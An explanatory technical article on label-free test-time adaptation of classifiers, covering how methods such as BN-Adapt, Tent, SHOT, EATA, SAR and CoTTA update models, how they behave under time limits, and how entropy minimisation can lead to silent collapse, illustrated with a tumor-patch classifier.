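# Test-time adaptation without labels: how it works, how it fails unnoticed, and what can be guaranteed

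## Adapting a model after deployment, and what "reliable" could mean

Test-time adaptation (TTA) changes a trained machine-learning model while it is in use, based on the inputs it receives and without the correct answers to them. It is meant to keep the model accurate on data that differ from its training data. Researchers have developed TTA mostly on image classifiers. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists later uses in speech recognition, robotics and language models.

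Suppose developers train a classifier on lymph-node sections from a few hospitals to tell whether a patch of 96 by 96 pixels contains tumor, then deploy it at a new hospital. The stain there is slightly different, and the scanner and patients may be too. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying such changes, includes this case under the name Camelyon17. A standard network correctly classified 93.2% of patches not used in training from its training hospitals, and 70.3% of patches from the new hospital, where half the patches contain tumor and random guessing would score 50%. Some of the 22.9-point gap may exist because the new hospital's slides are inherently harder to classify, since the two figures come from different slides. The 70.3% figure also varied across repeated training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

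Labels from the new hospital would show how well the classifier works there. But a pathologist has to spend time on each label, and it may come weeks late or never, while new slides keep arriving. TTA adapts the classifier using the slides alone, so nobody can directly check whether a given change helped or hurt.

### Source, target and risk

Write $P_s$ for the source distribution, the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ behind the training data, and $P_t$ for the target distribution, which the model meets in use. (Papers often call them in-distribution and out-of-distribution, or ID and OOD.) The source model $h_0$ is the trained model before any adaptation. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction against the true label, and the risk of a model $h$ on a distribution $P$ is its expected loss there:

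$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(h(x), y)].$$

The 0-1 loss is 1 when the predicted class is wrong and 0 when it is right, so risk under this loss is the error rate. The tissue classifier has a source risk of 6.8% and a target risk of 29.7%.

To judge an adapted model $h$, Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Whether to Adapt*, use its excess risk over a fixed baseline. With the source model as the baseline this is

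$$D = R_{P_t}(h) - R_{P_t}(h_0),$$

and a negative value means that adaptation helped. Suppose adaptation brought the error at the new hospital down to 25%. Then $D$ is −4.7 percentage points; had the error risen to 35%, $D$ would be +5.3. Patches on which the two models give the same answer cancel out of the difference, so only their disagreements matter. Notice too that the model with 25% error has improved and is still nearly four times as error-prone as it was at home. "Better than without adaptation" and "as good as before the move" are separate standards, and a method can meet one while missing the other.

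### Three kinds of shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ and $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, and the kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. Under covariate shift, the input distribution $p(x)$ changes but $p(y\mid x)$ does not, as when the new laboratory uses a paler stain but any given patch would get the same diagnosis as before. Under label shift, the class frequencies $p(y)$ change but the appearance of each class, $p(x\mid y)$, does not, as when the new hospital screens healthier patients and tumors are rarer. Under conditional shift, $p(y\mid x)$ changes, as when the new hospital's pathologists count small clusters of stray cells as tumor and the old hospital's did not.

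These categories overlap. Suppose a patch has an appearance that is four times as common among tumor patches as among healthy ones. If half of all patches contain tumor, the chance that this one does is 80%. If one in twenty does, the chance falls to about 17%, even though tumors look the same as before. Label shift therefore changes $p(y\mid x)$ too, but the class frequencies fully determine the change. A change in diagnostic criteria follows no such rule and may not change the inputs at all, so it is the hardest case to handle without labels.

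Niu and colleagues note that real shifts tend to be mixed, but benchmarks can hide this. The Camelyon17 patches in *WILDS* are half tumor and half healthy in both the training and test sets, so the benchmark has no label shift, though data from an actual new hospital very probably would.

### The protocol

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, set out the usual arrangement. Ordinary training on labeled data yields the source model $h_0$. Unlabeled batches of inputs then arrive in order, and batch $k$ may come from its own distribution $P_k$, so the target can drift. The adaptation method turns these batches into a sequence of models $h_1, h_2, \dots, h_t$. There is no single adapted model to grade, and the natural score is the average of each model's risk on the data it handled,

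$$\bar R_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_{P_k}(h_k),$$

which Schirmer and colleagues call the running test risk.

A model can be updated before or after it makes a prediction. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the update comes first. The model trains briefly on predicting how far the new image has been rotated, a task that needs no human label, and then classifies the image. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) updates at both points. The network recomputes the averages and spreads of its internal features on the current batch and uses them at once, but the gradient step that adjusts its parameters follows the prediction and takes effect only from the next batch. After an abrupt change in conditions, the model therefore predicts the first batch with parameters tuned to the old conditions.

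Researchers also run some methods offline, adapting on the whole test set before predicting any of it. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, Wang and colleagues report 44.0% error online and 42.3% offline. A clinic that needs answers the same day has to adapt online. Even the online experiments are easier than most deployments, because both groups shuffled their test data, whereas a camera in a forest can take forty pictures of the same deer in a row.

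The next choice is how long an update should last. The standard version of Test-Time Training discards each update after making its prediction, so a bad update can spoil at most one answer. The online version keeps the updated parameters and starts from them on the next input, so a harmful update also affects every later prediction. Keeping updates helps when the inputs keep coming from similar conditions. On corrupted ImageNet images, Sun and colleagues found that accuracy was still rising near the end of a stream of 50,000. On a small set of video frames, keeping updates raised accuracy only from 45.2% to 45.4%.

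A compromise between these extremes is to reset to the source model at chosen moments. Many experiments reset before each new type of shift, which is possible because the experimenter arranged the shifts. In a hospital, the stain can change without notice. The method RDumb instead resets at fixed intervals. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports sharp drops in accuracy right after each reset, and the interval is one more setting to choose. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, object that a fixed schedule resets the model whether or not it is failing, and that a full reset discards what it has usefully learned. Both papers promote their own alternatives, but the trade-off is real, because frequent resets limit both the damage and the benefit of adaptation.

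Methods also differ in what they keep from training. Niu and colleagues cite AR-TTA as a method that retains labeled source data during deployment, as an anchor. Others keep less. ActMAD stores summary statistics of source features, and EATA uses unlabeled source data to find which parameters to protect. Tent, CoTTA, SAR and MEMO need only the trained model and the incoming inputs, which suits a vendor who cannot give patient records to its customers. Test-Time Training requires a special training stage on source data before deployment, but that data doesn't have to be shipped with the model.

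"Source-free" means only that the update uses no source data. The alarm that Schirmer and colleagues add to such methods requires a labeled calibration set from the source distribution, and the certificates of Ariq and colleagues also require a labeled source sample. Anyone who wants both adaptation and a check on it will therefore usually have to keep some source data.

### The test sets

Much of the evidence comes from four test sets. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the validation photographs of the 1,000-class ImageNet task. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital damage such as JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C applies the same kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10, a set of small images in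 ten classes. Camelyon17 is the tissue-patch task from five hospitals. In iWildCam, also from *WILDS*, the task is to identify which of 182 animal species appears in photographs from camera traps absent from the training data.

Each corrupted photograph keeps the label of its original, so the first two come close to pure covariate shift. iWildCam is messier because the mix of animals differs from trap to trap, along with the light, background and vegetation. Its usual metric is macro F1, which scores each species on both missed animals and false identifications, then averages the scores so that rare species count as much as common ones. A standard network scored 47.0 on traps seen in training and 31.0 on new ones.

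Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C to test how a network copes with corruptions it has not trained on. TTA does train on the corrupted images, though without labels, so its ImageNet-C scores measure recovery from a corruption the network has already seen. WILDS includes only datasets on which the shift hurt performance, so it can't be used to estimate how often a change of hospital or camera does harm.

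### Silent failure

Wang and colleagues used Tent offline on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity and cut the average error from 40.8% to 14.3%, an excess risk of −26.5 points. They also tested a classifier trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). Adaptation raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%, an excess risk of +8.5 points.

Wang and colleagues could tell the two experiments apart because they had the labels. Tent adapts a model by making its predictions more confident, whether or not they are right, so an operator who watched only confidence could mistake the second case for a success. This is a silent failure, meaning a loss of accuracy that the signals available without labels do not show. Schirmer and colleagues write that failures of test-time adaptation "often occur silently", including some in which accuracy falls almost to zero.

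Whether a failure goes unnoticed depends on what people monitor. If a tissue model starts classifying every patch as healthy, anyone who counts its predictions will notice. If it only classifies more patches as healthy than before, the count is ambiguous, because the new hospital may really have fewer tumors. And if the diagnostic criteria have changed but the slides look the same, no statistic computed from the slides or the model's predictions can reveal the failure.

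### Four promises under one word

People who call an adapted model reliable may be promising any of four things. These promises rest on different assumptions, and meeting one does not guarantee the others.

"Reliable" could mean that we can estimate the model's accuracy on the target without target labels. Source accuracy alone is not enough for this. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes shifts, such as Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C, where networks with 92–95% source accuracy had target accuracies anywhere from 10% to 50%. The paper's estimate, which uses how often pairs of models agree, had an error of 11.99% for unadapted networks on that shift and 2.34% after adaptation with Tent. This result is impressive but empirical, with no stated probability that the next estimate will be as close. Checking whether adaptation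 helped also requires the source model's accuracy on the target, and the error was about five times as large for unadapted models.

The guarantee may instead be that an alarm will rarely go off without cause. Schirmer and colleagues compute a lower bound on the running test risk and an upper bound on the source risk, and raise an alarm when the first exceeds the second by more than a chosen tolerance. Under their assumptions, the probability of ever raising a false alarm, over the whole life of the stream, stays below a level fixed in advance. This guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it, so researchers have to show by experiment that a monitor catches real failures. Because the alarm compares the model's current performance with its performance on the source data, the tissue classifier with 25% error could rightly set it off even though adaptation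 had improved the classifier.

A third guarantee concerns the decision to deploy an update. Ariq and colleagues compute an upper bound on a candidate update's excess risk relative to the source model. They accept the update only if the bound is below zero by a chosen margin, and otherwise keep the source model. Under assumptions about the shift, the bound holds with a stated probability, and when it holds, an accepted update improves on the source model. The updated model may still be bad, for example if its error falls only from 60% to 50%. They say that finding a useful certificate of this kind for unrestricted adaptation of neural networks remains an open problem.

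Finally, there is proof that a prediction survives a bounded change to its input, and this is what "certified robustness" usually means. Hendrycks and Dietterich separate two ideas that the word robustness runs together. Corruption robustness is an average over the corruptions $c$ that a classifier $f$ is likely to meet, and adversarial robustness is a worst case over every change $\delta$ smaller than some budget $b$:

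$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\mathbb{P}(f(c(x)) = y)\big] \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\ \mathbb{P}(f(x+\delta)=y).$$

A robustness certificate is a worst-case guarantee. For a particular input $x$, it guarantees that $f(x+\delta)=f(x)$ for every perturbation $\delta$ within a set budget. The best-known way to get one is randomized smoothing, which averages predictions over many noisy copies of the input. The guarantee does not involve the true label $y$, so a tissue model that has collapsed into calling every patch healthy would be certified on every patch, at any budget, while missing every tumor. The certificate therefore cannot be used to estimate accuracy on the target data, detect that the model has degraded, or show that an update beat the source model. It also normally doesn't cover the hospital's change of stain, which recolors nearly every pixel of a patch and so moves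 the patch far outside a small budget.

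## How the model is updated from unlabeled inputs

Ordinary training adjusts a network to bring its predictions closer to the labels. Test-time adaptation has no labels, so it needs a substitute objective, such as matching the feature statistics seen in training or making predictions more confident. A network can improve on any such objective while its accuracy falls, and each method relies on an assumption about when that won't happen.

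### Replacing the normalization statistics

The simplest update involves no training at all. Many image classifiers contain batch normalization layers, a device that Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. For each internal feature $x$, the layer computes

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma\hat{x}+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the feature's mean and variance, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learns. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the current batch. Afterwards the layer switches to fixed values estimated over the training data, because Ioffe and Szegedy wanted each output to depend only on its own input.

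Those fixed values may no longer fit when the inputs change. Suppose a feature had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the old hospital's patches, and the new hospital's paler stain halves its value on every patch. A patch that would have scored 3, one standard deviation above average, now scores 1.5. With the stored statistics, the layer outputs $(1.5-2)/1=-0.5$, as if the patch were below average. With the new hospital's mean of 1 and standard deviation of 0.5, it outputs $(1.5-1)/0.5=1$, the same as at the old hospital.

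BN-Adapt makes this replacement in every batch normalization layer and leaves the learned weights alone. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, proposed it for corrupted images, and *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) proposed much the same thing that month. It also goes by the name AdaBN, as in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020). Since a small batch gives noisy estimates, Schneider and colleagues mix the source statistics $\mu_s$ with those of the test batch, $\mu_t$:

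$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t,$$

and do the same for the variance. Here $n$ is the number of images in the batch, and $N$ works as though that many source images had joined it. With $N=16$ and $n=8$, two thirds of the estimate comes from the source.

In 2020 this raised the average ImageNet-C accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, from 39.2% to 50.7% when the network could use all 50,000 images with a given corruption. Without any source statistics, the adapted network needed about eight images to beat the unadapted one, and the gain leveled off after 16 to 32.

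The method assumes that the shift acts mainly on the means and variances of features, and that the batch is a fair sample of the target data. If a batch contains only tumor patches, a feature that responds to tumor has a high mean there, and the layer subtracts that mean, removing the signal that made the patches recognizable. The gain also depends on the source model. For a large network pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, BN-Adapt raised the corruption error from 45.7 to 47.3, on a scale where the older network AlexNet scores 100.

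### Making predictions more confident

Tent starts with the same replacement and then trains. If the model gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$, the entropy of its prediction is

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c,$$

which is zero when the model is certain and largest when it rates all classes equally likely. Tent averages $H$ over the batch, computes the gradient with respect to the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$, and takes one step that lowers the average. These parameters make up less than 1% of the network, and the rest stays fixed. The restriction matters: when Wang and colleagues let entropy update every parameter, the result never beat the source model.

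Much of the benefit credited to Tent comes from the new statistics. Tent cut the error on CIFAR-10-C by 26.5 points, of which 23.5 came from replacing the statistics and 3 from the entropy step. The entropy step helped more on ImageNet-C, where it cut the error by 5.9 points, from 49.9% with new statistics alone to 44.0%.

The case for lowering entropy is that confident predictions tend to be right more often than hesitant ones. A two-class example shows what the step does to a single prediction. Let $z$ be the logit, the network's raw score for "tumor", and let $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ be the probability it assigns to tumor, so that a positive $z$ means a prediction of tumor. Then

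$$\frac{dH}{dp} = \log\frac{1-p}{p} = -z, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p).$$

Gradient descent subtracts this derivative, so a step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta z p(1-p)$ to $z$. This quantity doesn't depend on the true label and always has the same sign as $z$, so the step moves the logit away from zero and makes the model more confident in the class it already predicted.

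When $p=0.6$, the logit is $\log 1.5 \approx 0.405$ and the gradient is $-0.405 \times 0.24 \approx -0.097$. A step of size 1 raises the logit to 0.503 and the probability to 0.623. The cross-entropy loss (the negative log of the probability given to the true class) falls from 0.511 to 0.473 if the patch contains tumor, but rises from 0.916 to 0.976 if it is healthy.

Training with labels would have produced a gradient of $-0.4$ for a tumor patch and $+0.6$ for a healthy one. If the model is well calibrated, 60% of such patches contain tumor, so the gradients average to zero. Training with labels would then not move the logit on average, but Tent still does.

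Tent can still correct mistakes because its scales and shifts affect every image in the batch, so it can't set each logit separately. For example, a model might give three tumor patches logits of 1.5, 1.5 and −0.2, getting the third one wrong. If one shared shift is added to all three logits, a step of size 1 on the summed entropy raises the shift by 0.224 for each of the first two patches and lowers it by 0.050 for the third. The shift is then 0.398 and the third logit is about 0.2, which is now correct. If the third patch had been healthy, the same step would have made a correct prediction wrong.

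Tent assumes that the confident predictions in a batch are mostly right, and that the correction based on them also suits the uncertain ones. When that is false, repeated steps can make the model assign the whole batch to one class, which is called collapse. "Confident" here means moderately confident, because the push $|z|\,p(1-p)$ is largest at a probability of about 82% and shrinks toward both 50% and 100%.

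The evidence for the assumption is mixed. Wang and colleagues measured how entropy and loss changed across the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-100-C, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10-C. Both fell in most cases, but the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22. Tent also brought no improvement on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, new test sets that other researchers collected by repeating the original procedures. Accuracy is lower on these sets than on the original test sets, even without added noise or blur.

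### Training on the model's own guesses

Pseudo-labeling treats the model's top class as the true label and trains on it in the usual way. For the patch at $p=0.6$, the gradient is $-0.4$, about four times as large as Tent's, and neither gradient depends on the true label. For that reason, implementations often use only predictions above a confidence threshold.

SHOT, from Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, gets its pseudo-labels in a more careful way. It divides the network into a feature extractor and a final classifier, freezes the classifier, and trains the extractor until target images produce features that the old classifier can read. It works offline, on the whole target set. Its loss has three parts:

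$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x[H(p(x))]}_{\text{each prediction certain}} \;-\; \underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictions spread out}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x[-\log p_{\hat y(x)}(x)]}_{\text{fit to pseudo-labels}},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average prediction over the target set, $\hat y(x)$ is the pseudo-label of $x$ and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The middle term penalizes a model that puts every image in the same class.

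Liang and colleagues give an example of how training with only the first two terms can fail. An image of the second class receives the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Because the first class leads slightly, training pushes the output toward complete certainty in the wrong class. SHOT tries to avoid this by computing a center for each class, which is the average of all target images' features, weighted by the predicted probability that each image belongs to the class. It then labels every image by its nearest center, recomputes the centers from those labels, and labels the images once more. The image in the example could then get the right label if its features are close to those of other second-class images. This assumes that target images cluster by class and that the source model classifies enough images in each cluster correctly to identify the cluster's class.

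The term that spreads predictions out assumes that the classes are about equally common. Suppose 5% of the new hospital's patches contain tumor. A perfect, fully confident classifier would have $-H(\bar p) = -0.199$, while one that labeled half the patches as tumor would have $-0.693$, which counts as better because training minimizes the loss. Benchmarks with balanced classes don't expose this problem.

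### Choosing inputs and limiting drift

Tent gives every image in the batch a say in the update. EATA, from *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022), is more selective. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, traces the idea to the finding that adapting on high-entropy images can hurt performance. For each image, EATA computes a weight $S(x)$. The weight is zero if the prediction's entropy is too high, or if the prediction is too similar to a running average of earlier ones and so has little new to teach. EATA then lowers the weighted entropy, with a penalty for moving away from the source model:

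$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x[S(x)\,H(p(x))] + \lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{0})^2.$$

Here $\theta_i^0$ is the source value of parameter $i$, and $F_i$ is its Fisher information, which estimates how strongly the model's predictions on source data depend on that parameter. According to *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), the method updates only the parameters of the batch normalization layers. Without the penalty, the method is called ETA.

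EATA's filter treats low-entropy predictions as reliable, so it lets confident mistakes through. Its thresholds also need to be chosen carefully. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, set the entropy limit at $0.4\log C$ for $C$ classes. With two classes, this limit would admit only predictions with confidence above about 92%. Their version of EATA differed from BN-Adapt by an average of 0.09 points on CIFAR-10-C, which they take as a sign that filtering left the entropy step with little effect.

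The more likely cause is the similarity filter, which discarded any prediction whose cosine similarity to the running average was above 0.05. Once that average is spread evenly over ten classes, every possible prediction has a similarity of at least $1/\sqrt{10}\approx 0.32$, so the filter discards almost all of them. With 1,000 classes the minimum is about 0.03, so confident predictions can pass. A threshold that works on ImageNet-C can therefore prevent almost all updates on CIFAR-10-C.

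SAR, from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), keeps an entropy filter but changes how the step is taken. It first moves the parameters a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises entropy fastest,

$$\hat\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta H}{\|\nabla_\theta H\|},$$

computes a second gradient at $\theta+\hat\epsilon$, and applies that gradient to the original $\theta$. The aim, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) puts it, is to settle in a flat region of the entropy surface. The assumption is that a solution whose entropy barely changes when the parameters move will also tolerate the occasional bad update.

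SAR trains the model to lower its entropy, but it also assumes that a collapsed model is abnormally certain. It therefore tracks a moving average of entropy and restores the source parameters when the average falls below a limit. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), which extends SAR, reports that the filter and the two-gradient step together kept gradients in a normal range on a stream with severe class imbalance, but that adaptation was still unstable in a few cases, such as images with snow or frost.

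CoTTA, introduced in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022), addresses a target that keeps changing. It runs two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The teacher supplies the training targets, and the student learns to match them. The teacher's weights $\theta'$ then follow the student's weights $\theta$ slowly:

$$\theta' \leftarrow m\,\theta' + (1-m)\,\theta, \qquad m \text{ close to } 1.$$

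If the source model has low confidence in an image, the teacher averages its predictions over several altered copies of the image, according to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026). Finally, CoTTA resets a small random subset of the student's weights to their source values. If each weight had a 1% chance of being reset per batch, it would return to its source value about once every hundred batches.

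CoTTA assumes that averaged predictions are more accurate than single ones and that the source weights are still worth returning to. Averaging removes mistakes that vary from one copy or one moment to the next, but not mistakes that all of them share. It also slows the drift without stopping it. With $m=0.9999$, and ignoring restoration, the source model's share of the teacher's weights halves about every 6,900 updates. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, which repeats the CIFAR-10-C sequence 100 times, a CoTTA teacher with this setting eventually did worse than the paper's own alternative.

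### Moving the prototypes, or training on another task

T3A does the opposite of SHOT by keeping the feature extractor fixed and adapting only the final decision. It holds a prototype for each class, a typical feature vector, and assigns an image to the class whose prototype it matches best. As Guha Majumdar and Saha describe it, the method adjusts these prototypes using the features of unlabeled test images and leaves the network's weights unchanged. A bad prototype can therefore misplace the boundary between classes but can't damage the features. T3A assumes that the old features still separate the classes in the new data. If the paler stain makes the features of tumor and healthy patches too similar to tell apart, no adjustment to the prototypes will help.

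Test-Time Training, by Sun and colleagues, updates the model by training it to predict how far an image has been rotated, rather than using its own class predictions as a guide. The network has a shared feature extractor followed by two branches, one for the main task and one that classifies the rotation as 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Training on source data fits both branches together. At test time, the method rotates randomly altered copies of the image and updates only the shared extractor, so the main branch stays the same but receives different features. Unlike pseudo-labels, the rotation labels are always correct because the method applies the rotations itself.

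The method assumes that an update that improves rotation prediction also improves classification. Wang and colleagues object that too much progress on the auxiliary task could interfere with the main one. Rotation prediction suits photographs of dogs and cars, which are usually upright, but a patch of lymph-node tissue has no usual orientation, so the new hospital would need a different task. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) describes one in which the network reconstructs hidden parts of the image.

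### Transformers, prompts and language models

Most of these methods date from 2019 to 2023 and were developed for models with batch normalization. Transformers, the architecture behind most current vision and language models, usually have layer normalization instead. Layer normalization computes its mean and variance within a single example, so there are no stored source statistics to replace, and BN-Adapt cannot be applied. Tent can still train the scales and shifts, but it can no longer replace the statistics, which supplied most of its gain on CIFAR-10-C.

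In *AVROBUSTBENCH*, Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues (2025) tested the older updates on CAV-MAE, a transformer that classifies video clips from picture and sound, after corrupting both at once. On VGGSound-2C, which has 309 classes, the unadapted model scored 35.5%. Tent lowered the score to 19.1% and SAR to 26.1%, but EATA raised it to 43.0%. On Kinetics-2C, which has 32 classes, Tent made almost no difference (58.3% against 58.2%), SAR lowered the score to 43.6%, and EATA raised it to 61.2%.

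Maharana and colleagues suggest that EATA does better because it emphasizes low-entropy inputs. But SAR also has an entropy filter, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation. EATA's similarity filter or its anchor to the source model may matter as much, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Maharana and colleagues also tested READ, which updates the attention weights the network uses to combine picture and sound. It reached 38.7% on VGGSound-2C, but with both inputs corrupted, its attention shifted steadily toward the picture as the stream went on.

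Newer methods have more options for what to update. Niu and colleagues list prompts, low-rank adapters and the input itself, besides normalization layers and full networks. A low-rank adapter is a small add-on to a weight matrix that can change while the original matrix stays fixed. Prompts matter most for vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the classes. An update can adjust the numerical vectors that encode these descriptions without changing the network. The training objective often comes from earlier methods. MEMO, for example, averages the predictions for several altered copies of an image and lowers the entropy of that average, so it works on one image at a time. The same objective can train a prompt.

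For text, *CTTA-T* (2025) keeps CoTTA's teacher and random restoration, but restores the teacher's weights instead of the student's to avoid disturbing the parameters that make the predictions. Niu and colleagues distinguish test-time learning, which changes the model's state, from test-time scaling, which uses more computation on an answer and usually leaves no lasting change. With larger language models, some systems combine the two by having the model answer a question many times and then updating it toward the most common answer. This is pseudo-labeling with a vote instead of a single guess, and it assumes that the most common answer is usually correct. If the model misunderstands a question in the same way on every attempt, the vote will be nearly unanimous and wrong. Feedback from a tool, such as running a program to see whether it works, is better evidence, but it is closer to having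 a label.

### When adaptation takes time

Benchmarks usually let each method finish its update before the next batch arrives. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) tests nine methods without waiting for their updates to finish, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. In the harshest of its hard-deadline tests, a batch of 64 images arrives every 39.9 milliseconds, about as fast as the unadapted network can process them. A method that is still processing an earlier batch misses new ones, and missed batches count as wrong.

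| Method | Accuracy with unlimited time (%) | Time per batch (ms) | Batches served at full speed (%) | Accuracy at full speed, missed batches counted as wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2 | 38.7 | 100.0 | 18.2 |
| NEO | 22.1 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 22.1 |
| LAME | 17.4 | 40.3 | 98.8 | 17.3 |
| AdaBN (BN-Adapt) | 31.7 | 41.1 | 97.2 | 30.8 |
| Tent | 42.9 | 97.1 | 41.2 | 16.6 |
| ETA | 48.4 | 97.7 | 41.0 | 18.7 |
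| SHOT-IM | 42.4 | 121.0 | 33.2 | 13.5 |
| DeYO | 48.8 | 129.7 | 31.8 | 14.3 |
| CMF | 49.1 | 160.1 | 25.1 | 11.5 |
| SAR | 44.1 | 195.2 | 20.6 | 7.8 |

NEO adjusts features and LAME adjusts output probabilities, both without gradients. SHOT-IM is SHOT without its pseudo-labels, and DeYO and CMF are newer gradient-based methods. CMF has the highest average accuracy with unlimited time, but BN-Adapt leads by a wide margin at full speed. SAR, which needs two gradients per step, processes so few batches at that speed that it would need 149.5% accuracy on them to match BN-Adapt.

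Almost all of the delay comes after the prediction. A gradient-based method returns its predictions for the current batch only about 1.2 milliseconds late, then takes 56 to 154 milliseconds to update while new batches arrive. The unlimited-time ranking becomes reliable again when batches arrive more slowly. At a quarter of the full rate, its average rank correlation with the timed ranking is 0.97, compared with −0.19 at full speed. The unlimited-time ranking is probably a good guide for a pathology laboratory that processes slides overnight, but it isn't for a busy video system.

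Sreeram and colleagues also tested two other kinds of pressure, one in which late answers gradually lose value and one with a fixed budget for adaptation. Over all 240 combinations of corruption and time limit, ETA came first in 103 and CMF in 29, although ETA had come first on none of the 15 corruptions when time was unlimited. These counts come from one graphics card, one random seed and default settings. On a vision transformer, NEO came first most often under time pressure but never offline.

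Stopping adaptation partway can leave a model far worse than if it had never started. Under a fixed budget of one second of extra computation per corruption, the six gradient-based methods ran out of time within about 20 batches and stopped updating. Five of them fell to 0.1% accuracy, the rate of random guessing among 1,000 classes, while SHOT-IM stayed at 32.2%. Sreeram and colleagues attribute the difference to normalization statistics. SHOT-IM had kept those of the source model, whereas the other methods were left with running averages built from too few batches. Anyone who may need to halt adaptation should therefore keep a copy of the source model, including its statistics.

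## How adaptation fails without showing it

Tent trains a model to lower the average entropy of its predictions, but one of the worst results adaptation can produce also reaches the lowest possible entropy, zero. A tissue classifier that answers "tumor" for every patch with complete certainty has zero entropy, and so does a perfect classifier that is certain of every answer. On data with $C$ equally common classes, the constant answer is right with probability $1/C$, which is 50% on Camelyon17, 10% on CIFAR-10-C and 0.1% on ImageNet-C.

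In the extreme form of collapse, a model gives the same answer for every input. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) uses a wider definition, under which a model has collapsed once its probability of predicting some class has gone to zero although that class still occurs. A wildlife classifier that stopped reporting ocelots would have collapsed by this definition, even if it handled the other 181 species well. This is much harder to notice than a constant answer.

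### From a biased batch to a collapsed model

An entropy step pushes each prediction toward the class it already favors. Because all images share the same parameters, the majority in a batch also pushes the other predictions toward its own class. Suppose the tissue model classifies every patch correctly, with a logit of 1.5 for tumor patches and −1.5 for healthy ones. A run of slides from cancer patients produces batches of eight tumor patches and two healthy ones. The only adjustable parameter is a shift added to every logit, and adaptation takes steps of size 1 to reduce the average entropy.

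The pushes would cancel if the batch had five patches of each kind. Because it has eight tumor patches and two healthy ones, the first step raises every logit by 0.134, and the next batch raises them again. After 13 batches the shift is 1.59, which brings the healthy patches to a logit of about 0.09, so the model classifies them as tumor. They now push in the same direction as the tumor patches, so even a balanced batch would move the shift further in the wrong direction.

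Over those 13 batches, average entropy falls from 0.475 to 0.282 and average confidence rises from 82% to 87%, so someone watching only entropy or confidence would see steady improvement. But accuracy on the batch drops from 100% to 80%, and it would be 50% on a balanced set.

Real networks also collapse, even without a biased stream. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, the paper behind SAR, ran Tent on shuffled ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise, using a network with group normalization, which computes its statistics within each image. The network adapted normally at severity 3, but at severity 5 it came to predict one class for every image. During this collapse, the size of its gradient jumped and then fell almost to zero. The fall is expected because the entropy gradient vanishes when a model is certain of every prediction, which also leaves the model stuck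 in that state. The jump could serve as a warning, but the paper notes that gradient sizes differ between models and types of shift, which makes a general threshold hard to set.

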